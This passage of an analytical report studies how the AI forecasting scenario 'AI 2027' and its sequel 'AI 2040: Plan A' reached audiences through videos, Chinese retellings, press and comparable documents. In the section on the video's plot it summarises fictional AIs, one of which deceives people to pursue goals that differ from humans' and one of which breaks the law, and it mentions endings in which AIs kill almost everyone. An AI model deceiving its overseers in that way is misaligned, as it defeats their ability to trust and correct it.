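| Views from links outside YouTube | 4% | 1.1% |

Some of these numbers are rough. The makers assumed that the second video took as much staff time as the first, about 450 hours, without asking the staff again. Its total cost divided by its hours watched comes to 42 cents per hour, not 39. The *AI 2027* video had been out three months longer, though views of both had tailed off by then.

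An average view of the *AI 2027* video lasted between nine and ten minutes. That is more than three times Similarweb's estimate for an average visit to the scenario's website, but the website's average includes people who left immediately, and YouTube may not count such short visits as views. A view of that length is too short to reach the committee's vote, let alone either ending. As with the text, nobody outside the team knows how many people got that far.

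### What an hour of viewing is worth

Eleven cents for an hour of viewing is far cheaper than advertising. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, estimated that YouTube advertising buys about eight minutes of viewing per dollar, or $7.50 an hour, and that a Super Bowl advertisement costs about the same. They put the total cost of the *AI 2027* video at $126,000 instead of $160,000 because they had a lower figure for staff time, which would bring the hourly cost below eleven cents.

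But the price was low because the video was a hit. If it had got 50,000 views, the most its makers expected, and people had watched for just as long, each hour would have cost about $20. Another group with $160,000 to spend therefore can't count on paying 11 cents an hour. The second video also did far better than the makers' original forecast, which is somewhat reassuring, but two successes from one team are weak evidence of what other teams can expect.

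80,000 Hours is also unsure how much an hour of viewing is worth. People who find a video on YouTube are less likely to be the people it wants to reach, and they may pay less attention than readers do, but most of them would never have found its website. The organisation guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the site. At the lowest value, 11 cents per hour of viewing becomes $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading, which the makers say still compares well with the organisation's other programmes.

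The guess is so wide because the makers have little data on who watches or whether anyone acts differently afterwards. A commenter who evaluates animal charities asked what the videos were supposed to achieve. The team replied that it had not settled on a final measure of success, which was its biggest open question.

### Why this video and not the other

The makers' retrospective lists 14 possible reasons why the *AI 2027* video did well, from the presenter's charm to the cinematic lighting. The same people made another video with a similar budget and the same presenter, so comparing the two helps narrow down the list.

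People were more likely to click on the MechaHitler video when YouTube offered it to them, and they watched a larger share of it, so neither clicks nor attention can explain the gap. The makers suspect that people shared the *AI 2027* video more, and the last row of the table supports this. But outside links brought only 4% of its 8.9 million views, or about 360,000, so they can't directly account for a difference of over 6 million. They could account for it indirectly if an early burst of interest led YouTube to recommend the video to more people.

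The launch audience wasn't large enough to explain the result either. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) introduced the video to a newsletter with over 500,000 subscribers. Even if every subscriber had watched, they would have accounted for less than 6% of the views. The click-through rate also rose over time, so people who came across the video on YouTube seem to have been more interested in it than the organisation's own readers.

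Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to watch the second video twice "so that YouTube knows to show it to every person on the internet". The makers saw no clear effect on its views, though they think he brought them subscribers. Paying for a video on a popular channel works better. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

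The makers also kept changing the video's title and thumbnail after release, a step they call crucial. They used a YouTube feature that shows different versions to different viewers and compares the results. This gave them data from the intended audience to guide their choices, unlike the choice of the scenario's own title. 80,000 Hours has not published the test results, so it's unclear how many views the changes added.

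The subject may also have drawn viewers. 80,000 Hours thinks *AI 2027* "seems to do well by default" and gives two examples besides its own video. The BBC World Service's video about the scenario did unusually well for that channel, and one by the YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan did 8.1 times as well as her average. The success of all three videos on very different channels is the best evidence that the scenario itself attracted viewers, whoever presented it. The evidence would be stronger if 80,000 Hours had looked at every video about *AI 2027*, because videos that few people watched are harder to remember.

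### A plot that suits the screen

In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana and Floyd explain that they chose the scenario because a wide audience would watch a good story even from people it had never heard of. They thought a video arguing that AI might threaten humanity's existence would depend more on viewers already trusting the channel.

*AI 2027* gave video makers most of what a scriptwriter needs. Its dated headings became narration, with the narrator announcing each new month, and its numbered AIs became characters with distinct personalities. 80,000 Hours compares Agent-2 to the relentlessly earnest heroine of the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*, and Agent-3 to a company that breaks the law because its owners told it only to maximise profit. Agent-4 knows that its goals differ from ours and deceives people to get its way. Viewers learn about three degrees of what researchers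 call misalignment from these characters rather than from a lecture.

The story's turning point also works well on video. When the committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, Floyd asks viewers to "pause and actually think" about how they would vote. This keeps some of the interactivity of the website, where readers have to choose an ending. The two endings also give viewers a reason to keep watching after the first.

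Floyd had to be more inventive with other parts. He stacks blocks on a table to show how much computing power the AIs use, and admits that he doesn't have enough blocks for Agent-0. To explain accelerating progress, he reminds viewers how quickly Covid cases rose in March 2020. Shumer built his essay on the same comparison seven months later.

One person who had already read *AI 2027* commented that the video had a stronger emotional effect on them than the text. Others treated videos as a substitute for reading it. *AI 2027: Fact or Fiction?*, a notice for a discussion event, included instructions to read the report or watch one of two videos, Floyd's or a 37-minute one from the channel Species. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast opened an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo by playing the soundtrack of Floyd's video, so that listeners would know the story.

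### The first Chinese coverage

Chinese writers began retelling the scenario within a day, without help from the launch team. Researchers searched Chinese-language news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs, then examined nine items, mostly from the first few days.

The most prominent was an article by the technology publication New Intelligence Era, which appeared on the messaging app WeChat and then on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its headline said the doomsday timeline had arrived and superintelligence would take over the world in 2027, while humans became "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. Other headlines were calmer, such as "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article". All nine included the year 2027, the part of the title that had caused the authors so much trouble.

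Chinese retellings often left out China. New Intelligence Era's timeline omitted everything about the country, including the theft of Agent-2 and the race that drives the plot. A subtitled excerpt of Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the authors, uploaded to the video site Bilibili, stopped before the chapter about China. The researchers think the writers probably censored themselves, since the *AI 2027* website was accessible in China without special software. A few bloggers covered the race, though one referred to China only as "East Big".

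Several articles also gave the scenario's length as 76 pages, when it has 71. Independent readers are unlikely to all make the same mistake, so some of the writers were probably summarising each other's articles.

The researchers found only one full Chinese translation, made with Google's AI model Gemini, and it had 105 views. A discussion of the scenario on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had 155,480, almost 1,500 times as many. The gap doesn't quite show that people want summaries rather than full texts, because many of the Zhihu users seemed to know the English original, and anyone who could read that had no use for a machine translation. The translation also had no well-known outlet behind it, while Zhihu listed the discussion among its trending posts. Some of the summaries did just as badly, and the science fiction article, which was among the most faithful, had 24 views two weeks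 after the launch. Translating a document is not enough to give it readers in another language, because somebody with an audience also has to present it.

### Memes, readings and a visual novel

Some retellings carried almost none of the scenario's content. Somebody made a clip of an anime girl dancing in front of the website's dashboard, and a San Francisco bar played it at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". The AI Futures Project joked that this was exactly what it had been going for. The clip could still remind people that the scenario existed, because the dashboard was so recognisable.

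A YouTuber named Wes went through the scenario page by page. At the end, he withheld his opinion because he wanted to hear his viewers' first, and the video got 575 comments. A video like this keeps most of the scenario's detail, and viewers need little more than time to follow it.

*AI 2040: Plan A* has an unofficial visual novel, an illustrated story that people click through. Mowshowitz recommends it for "minds very different from my own". One admirer of the plan wanted someone to fund a Netflix-quality version.

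### What a retelling leaves out

A small mistake can grow from one retelling to the next. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, one of its possible endings, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), an eight-minute video illustrated with AI-generated scenes, moves this to 2035. The narrator says "mid-2030s", so somebody may have added an "s" to "mid-2030". The video's description says that the paper predicts extinction within a decade of 2027. The Free Press Journal's *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, an Indian news story about the BBC video, gives the date as 2037 and presents extinction as certain, promising footage of "exactly how it will happen".

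The BBC World Service video included a critic, Gary Marcus, who called the scenario extremely unlikely to happen soon. But it told the race ending as the main story and left the other ending to the last 75 seconds, when co-author Thomas Larsen describes it. Viewers who stopped before then would not have known that the scenario had a second ending.

The 80,000 Hours video was over four times as long and kept the choice, but one critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that viewers would not realise how heavily the forecast relied on the authors' intuitions, and would think that most experts agreed with it. Another critic, Matt Reardon, objected that the video didn't make an argument. 80,000 Hours came to partly agree. When it released its third long video, about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it wrote that the first two had been "circling around the central message"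 and that it now wanted to go through a whole argument for worrying about AI. The new video still adapted a fictional scenario from the book.

Mowshowitz thinks that authors should expect this. Under the heading "You Only Get Five Words", he writes that most people who come across Plan A will not read it and will reduce it to a few sentences. His list of the ideas most likely to survive is short:

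- Slow down AI development.
- Make a deal with China to do it.
- Monitor the world's main sources of computing power.
- Let each side threaten to destroy the other's computing power if it cheats.
- Expect change to feel very fast anyway.

Axios reporter Ashley Gold summarized the plan as "slow everything down". Mowshowitz says this isn't technically wrong but is easy to misunderstand, since under the plan superintelligence still arrives in 2040, after years of explosive economic growth.

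His list also omits the proposal that AI companies make all their research public, which he describes as a key focus of the plan. Kokotajlo cares enough about this to have drawn a diagram explaining why. It may have been left out because it takes a paragraph to explain, while most people already have an opinion about slowing down or dealing with China. Authors can't stop people from shortening their work, but they can choose the sentence they most want kept and make it easy to repeat.

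## Documents with similar features and different reach

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on why *AI 2027* spread is its sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026. Largely the same people wrote it, Lightcone worked on the website again, and Scott Alexander again introduced it on his blog. The comparison is limited because the authors changed several things at once and there is no known count of the sequel's visitors.

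A few other documents share only some of *AI 2027*'s features. They include a bestselling book that Lightcone helped to promote, two sets of scenarios for European policymakers, and a plain 2021 blog post whose story Daniel Kokotajlo wanted to finish in *AI 2027*.

### What changed in the sequel

| | *AI 2027* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast | Recommendation |
| Endings | Extinction, or a lucky escape | A hopeful one, with short sketches of other plans |
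| Year in the title | About two years away | 14 years away |
| Supplements | 5 | 17, including a list of common questions |
| Alexander's role | Co-author | Contributor, but not a listed author |
| Launch-day press | *New York Times* column | First look in Axios |
| Long podcast interview | Same day | Recorded almost three weeks later |

The AI Futures Project wrote in the introduction to *AI 2027* that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Mowshowitz recalls critics complaining that it offered no practical way forward. Even the happier ending was more a desperate last attempt than a strategy. Plan A answers that complaint. It starts similarly, but then the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would.

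*Plan A* is harder to summarize than *AI 2027*, which anyone could describe as what a group of forecasters thought would happen. *Plan A* is part forecast and part wish, and according to Mowshowitz many people struggled to tell which parts were which. A supplement separates the two, but few people who come across a scenario on social media will open a supplement. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, said his first reaction was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He later decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and that the plan was the best available.

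The year in the title is also harder to interpret. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives three reasons why the delay should last a decade or two rather than fifty years. Arms control deals tend to collapse. China might hide some of its chips and train a dangerous AI on them, which the authors think would take it more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, it gets harder to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI on ordinary hardware. These reasons support a date around 2040, but not 2040 exactly. Alexander says the story has an intelligence explosion soon after the AIs take over some government powers in 2040 "just for narrative flow". He would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

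In the default forecast of "AI 2040", superintelligence arrives in 2030. When Rodriguez and Cox released their interview with Kokotajlo, his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The title therefore leaves out the most alarming dates. Someone who remembered the January 2026 headlines about a delayed "doom timeline" might have taken it for another delay, though there is no evidence of how many people did.

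### A less dramatic plot

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on a theft, a leaked memo and a vote, while much of Plan A depends on inspectors counting chips. Alexander explains in his summary that the United States and China would trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips through customer records and the enormous power use of data centres, then move them to sites that the other side could inspect. This detail is more useful to a government than a story about a rogue AI called Agent-4, but it's harder to turn into a gripping video.

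Things go well in the middle of the story, which Alexander calls a "pleasant fantasy". AI makes the economy grow so fast that every American receives a yearly payment that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Mowshowitz thinks the scenario would probably have spread better with less economic growth in the 2030s, but he defends the authors for describing what they really expect. He also agrees with the journalist Shakeel Hashim that slower growth would hardly affect the recommendations.

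If so, the authors lost some credibility with sceptics by including details that their policy didn't need. One forum commenter had found *AI 2027* "overly optimistic, but not wholly fantastical", and called the sequel "wildly speculative". This fits Mowshowitz's guess, though one comment is weak evidence.

A hopeful story could also help a document spread. Berger and Milkman found that positive newspaper articles were more likely than negative ones to make the most-emailed list, and one reader's whole response to Plan A was "Finally, a positive path". But Plan A isn't a cheerful document. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if the world adopted the plan, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The authors put the chance of anything like the plan happening at only 5–20%.

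### The launch

Axios got the first look at Plan A. Kevin Roose's column on *AI 2027* had summarised the plot, but the Axios article is a page of short bullet points that quotes only Kokotajlo and Larsen. It calls Plan A an "essay" and a "proposal" and never mentions that it is a story. Readers would learn what the authors want but would have no plot to retell.

An exclusive in Axios may have suited the authors, even if a long newspaper column would have brought more visitors. It was a sensible way to reach congressional staff, because many Axios readers work in politics and are more likely than most people to care about a proposal for a deal with China.

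Alexander wrote less of *Plan A* than of *AI 2027*, and he and the team decided not to list him as an author. One reason was to give him "more latitude to discuss it the way I like with less PR blowback". He could still direct his readers to the scenario, and it was harder for journalists to treat his jokes as the AI Futures Project's position.

The website probably got at least as much care as the first one. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* had described the sequel as "soon-to-be-released". In a comment below the AI Futures Project's launch post, one of Lightcone's staff said that he had worked on it for many months and some colleagues for longer. The authors still warned that the experience was "significantly better on a normal computer" than on a phone, so anyone who opened a link from X on their phone would have seen the weaker version.

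### How people responded

The missing traffic count is not evidence that Plan A failed to attract readers, because Lightcone's figure of 9 million views for *AI 2027* came out almost nine months after the launch, and Plan A is only five months old. The lack of an early announcement is slightly more informative, since the authors reported almost a million visitors within weeks in 2025 and are not known to have done the same this time. But they may have been busy, or have stopped treating visitor numbers as the goal.

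Well-known people did notice it. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, praised its push for transparency. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, though he doubted it would work as written. The economist Tyler Cowen reposted a criticism by Maxwell Tabarrok, who thought events had overtaken any plan to pause. Two days after the launch, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), mocked the authors in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* for underestimating how long physical things take. He asked "Did you consider the barnacles?" in a particularly scornful comment on the website's picture of a data centre in the ocean.

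Hotz's reply shows another risk of a richly illustrated site. He could attack a generated picture in a few lines without going through the supplements on economics, and his readers could enjoy the joke without opening Plan A.

Several people who responded early admitted that they hadn't finished the plan. The person who started *ai 2040 plan a thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum had "only read a bit of it". A LessWrong user wrote several long comments arguing that the plan should restrict the publication of AI research, then admitted to only skimming it and explained that "there is a rhetorical advantage to replying quickly". A busy comment section is therefore poor evidence that people are reading the document.

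Tabarrok's dispute with Larsen was also about a summary. When Tabarrok described the plan as a pause to work out what to do, Larsen asked, "Have you read the scenario?" He explained that the team wanted to move quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and pause only then. Tabarrok answered that the plan's number one recommendation was to "Buy Time". He had a point, since the four-sentence version of the plan that Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox a few weeks later began with the same two words.

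### Accepting the premise

The change from forecast to recommendation also affected who could enjoy the document. *AI 2027* tried to convince people that superintelligence could arrive soon, and a sceptic could test its argument or just read it as a thriller. *Plan A* asks people to consider chip restrictions, inspections and a treaty with China, which make sense only if the danger is real.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, found the new website so implausible that he didn't know where to start. He described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar observation, though he had more sympathy for the plan. He thought its critics would be right if AI turned out to be a normal technology, but that their position made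 no sense if superintelligence was possible by 2030, and he wasn't sure which was the case.

A policy proposal also gives people something to oppose. The technologist Ramez Naam accepted that the authors meant well but called their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Others thought the plan too slow, too fast, or too trusting of China. *AI 2027* had plenty of critics too, but they mostly argued that it was wrong. A controversial policy may attract more attention than a forecast, since people care about what governments might do to them, but fewer people may share it because sharing a plan can look like endorsing it. It's unclear from the evidence which effect was larger.

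The intended audience may matter more than the size of the response. One person in the same thread said they had always struggled to understand who these scenarios were for, since much of the content was too strange for ordinary politicians. Someone replied that politicians' staff probably read them and that writing them raises the authors' status. The same person guessed that Senator Bernie Sanders would have been less likely to interview Kokotajlo if Kokotajlo hadn't written *AI 2027*, in which case a document can influence a senator who never reads it.

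Alexander also suggests that Plan A may have its influence later. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis and depends on which plans are ready by then. A plan written for a future crisis could have modest traffic in July 2026 and still succeed. Authors can use this argument to excuse any poor launch, but Kokotajlo's earlier work did become famous late.

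### A post that became famous later

Kokotajlo's 2021 post, "What 2026 Looks Like", had a year in its title and told a single story, but it had no dedicated website and there is no sign of a press campaign. He has said that its early success inspired *AI 2027*, but it became more widely known only years later.

The text stayed the same, so its style and structure can't explain why more people cared about it in 2025 than in 2021. In the meantime, ChatGPT had made AI a subject of general interest, several of Kokotajlo's predictions had come true, and his departure from OpenAI had made him a public figure. *AI 2027* then gave people a reason to look up his earlier work. 80,000 Hours told its subscribers in July 2025 that the post had "proved prescient", as a reason to take the new scenario seriously. A year later, Mowshowitz cited both documents as a reason to read Plan A.

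The 2021 post and *AI 2027* each brought readers to the other. It is hard to tell how much each helped, especially since there are no known view counts for the post. Selection also explains part of the post's fame, since many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and there is little reason to revisit the ones that failed.

The year in the title may have helped the post more in the long run than at the start, because people had an obvious occasion to check it against reality once 2026 arrived. They will have the same occasion to check *AI 2027* next year.

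### A book with the same web designers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, five months after *AI 2027*. Lightcone collaborated with MIRI on the launch, partly because of its success with the scenario. It built the book's website, worked on marketing materials, and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the publisher to change what Oliver Habryka calls a "horrible cover".

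The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, but Habryka wrote in Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal that it "didn't quite rise to the level of prominence of AI 2027". He gave no numbers, and book sales are hard to compare with website visits. A book can become a bestseller with thousands of sales a week, while a website with that many visitors would seem unsuccessful. However, someone who buys a book is probably more likely to read a large part of it than someone who clicks on a link.

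Both projects had well-known authors, frightening endings and help from Lightcone. So if Habryka is right about their prominence, these features don't guarantee the same reach. The most obvious difference is the price. Anyone who heard about *AI 2027* could open all of it immediately and send it to ten friends for free. The book's website has answers to common questions about the danger from AI, but readers still have to buy or borrow the book. That extra step would lower R, the number of new readers each reader brings in.

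The book's title probably worked better than "AI 2027" in one respect, because people who never open the book still learn its main claim from the cover, while people who saw only "AI 2027" learned a date that its authors thought was a little early. Habryka says the book was a "higher fidelity" message and emphasised more of the points he cares about. That is an advantage if the aim is to persuade people, even if fewer of them hear about it.

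Lightcone also made the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on the Democratic Party that had nothing to do with AI. The report had no year in its title and no story, but Habryka lists 13 news organisations that covered it, from *The Nation* on the left to the *New York Post* on the right. The same designers therefore worked on a forecast, a book campaign and a political report that all got national attention. This could be because their designs are very effective, because they get to choose among promising projects, or because the authors who hire them have good connections.

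### Scenarios for policymakers

Some groups that write about the future of AI don't want a mass audience. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, produced five scenarios with ten endings between them. This shows uncertainty more honestly than a single story does, and it suits officials who need to prepare for several possibilities. But it gives journalists no single plot to summarise or date to put in a headline.

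The British government has also published scenarios with a year in the title. The Government Office for Science released *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) on 15 June 2026, just over three weeks before Plan A. The office had developed an earlier set in 2023 and published it in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. The new document begins with the warning "This is not a statement of policy". A government office has good reason to include this warning, since reporters might otherwise present an imagined disaster as an official forecast.

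There are no known audience figures for either set. A small audience wouldn't show that the scenarios had failed, because they may have been intended only for a few dozen officials to use in testing a policy. Titles in both sets include a year, which is common in writing about the future, including writing that nobody expects to go viral.

### The features side by side

The table compares the five main documents with the book and the 2021 post. "None known" means there is no known evidence of the feature, and a dash means the available evidence isn't enough to tell.

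| Document | Known author | Year in title | Single storyline | Interactive page | Same-day newspaper or news site | Same-day podcast | Nearby model release | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Within AI | No | No | No | None known | Yes | GPT-4o, 3 weeks before | No count, but investors and officials passed it around |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes, with two endings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 days before | Over 9 million views in 2025 |
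| "Something Big Is Happening" | Within AI | No | No | No | Next day | None known | Two models, 5 days before | Over 75 million impressions in two days |
| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" | Among investors | Yes | Yes | No | Next day | None known | Two models, 17 days before | Over 22 million impressions |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | None known | Disputes over Mythos and Fable | No known count |
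| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yes | No | In part | Companion site | – | – | – | *New York Times* bestseller |
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | Not widely | Yes | Yes | No | None known | None known | – | No known count, famous years later |

Matt Shumer's essay spread widely without four of the seven features, so none of those four is necessary for wide reach. It had no year in the title, no storyline, no interactive page and no known podcast on launch day. The Citrini essay also had no interactive page and no known launch-day podcast.

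Shumer's essay also had no known newspaper coverage on the day it was published, though *Fortune* republished it the next morning. Early press coverage may be necessary even if the exact day doesn't matter. But the essay had over 20 million impressions by the end of its first 24 hours, so journalists were partly reacting to its popularity, whereas coverage that an author arranges in advance can help cause a document's success.

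Nobody can rule out that a document needs a known author to spread widely, mainly because "known" can be defined so loosely. Each of the main documents had an author whom some group already trusted, whether AI researchers, blog readers or investors. But almost anyone who writes a long essay about AI has some experience that a journalist could later call a credential. To test this properly, someone would have to rate the authors' fame without knowing how widely their documents spread.

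The column on model releases is even less useful because releases are so frequent. When Plan A launched, the news was about the US government's response to Anthropic's latest models, which both Alexander and Mowshowitz mention.

To test whether a feature is enough to make a document spread widely, we need examples that had the feature but didn't spread widely, and the table has hardly any. The closest is "What 2026 Looks Like", which had a specific year and a good story but didn't get a large audience straight away. Alap Shah's companion pieces to the Citrini essay got much less attention than the essay itself, so his name was not enough to make a piece popular.

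*Plan A* should be the strictest test of whether a famous team, a date in the title and a beautiful website are enough for a document to spread widely. It had almost everything that *AI 2027* had except, as far as is known, a podcast interview on launch day. If *Plan A* had a reported total of only 50,000 visitors, it would be hard to believe that those features are enough. A large total would be harder to interpret.

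### Why the comparison can't isolate a cause

*AI 2027* had every feature in the table, so any one of them could have been decisive to its success, or each could have helped a little. The documents that lack a feature also differ from it in length, subject, platform and date, which makes it hard to tell which explanation is right. Seven features that can each be present or absent have 128 possible combinations, and the table covers only seven documents.

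Many of the other combinations hardly exist, because well-known authors find it easier to book a podcast, raise money for a website and interest a newspaper. A document by an unknown writer with an expensive microsite and a *New York Times* column would be very informative, but there may never be one.

The documents also got into the comparison because they did well or had ties to one that did, so they can't be used to work out a success rate. For example, two of the four main documents that clearly spread have a year in the title. If half of all scenario documents have one, documents with and without a year succeed equally often. If only 10% have one, documents with a year succeed nine times as often as the rest, and if 90% do, they succeed a ninth as often. Nobody has counted the forgotten documents, so the real share is unknown.

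A sequel also complicates the comparison because it inherits an audience. The AI Futures Project put a link to *AI 2040* at the top of the *AI 2027* website, so people who look up the old scenario can find the new one without a recommendation. The team also had newsletter subscribers and a reputation that it had lacked in early 2025.

Suppose the first scenario reached a million people, as in the earlier example, from a launch audience of 200,000 and an R of 0.8. If the sequel started with 500,000 people because of the first one's fame, it would also reach a million with an R of only 0.5, even though readers were much less keen to share it.

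Plan A's connection to *AI 2027* could also have worked against it. People who had laughed at the earlier document's changing dates might have ignored anything else from the same team, and a second dashboard was less novel than the first. Only a breakdown of where Plan A's visitors came from could separate these effects.
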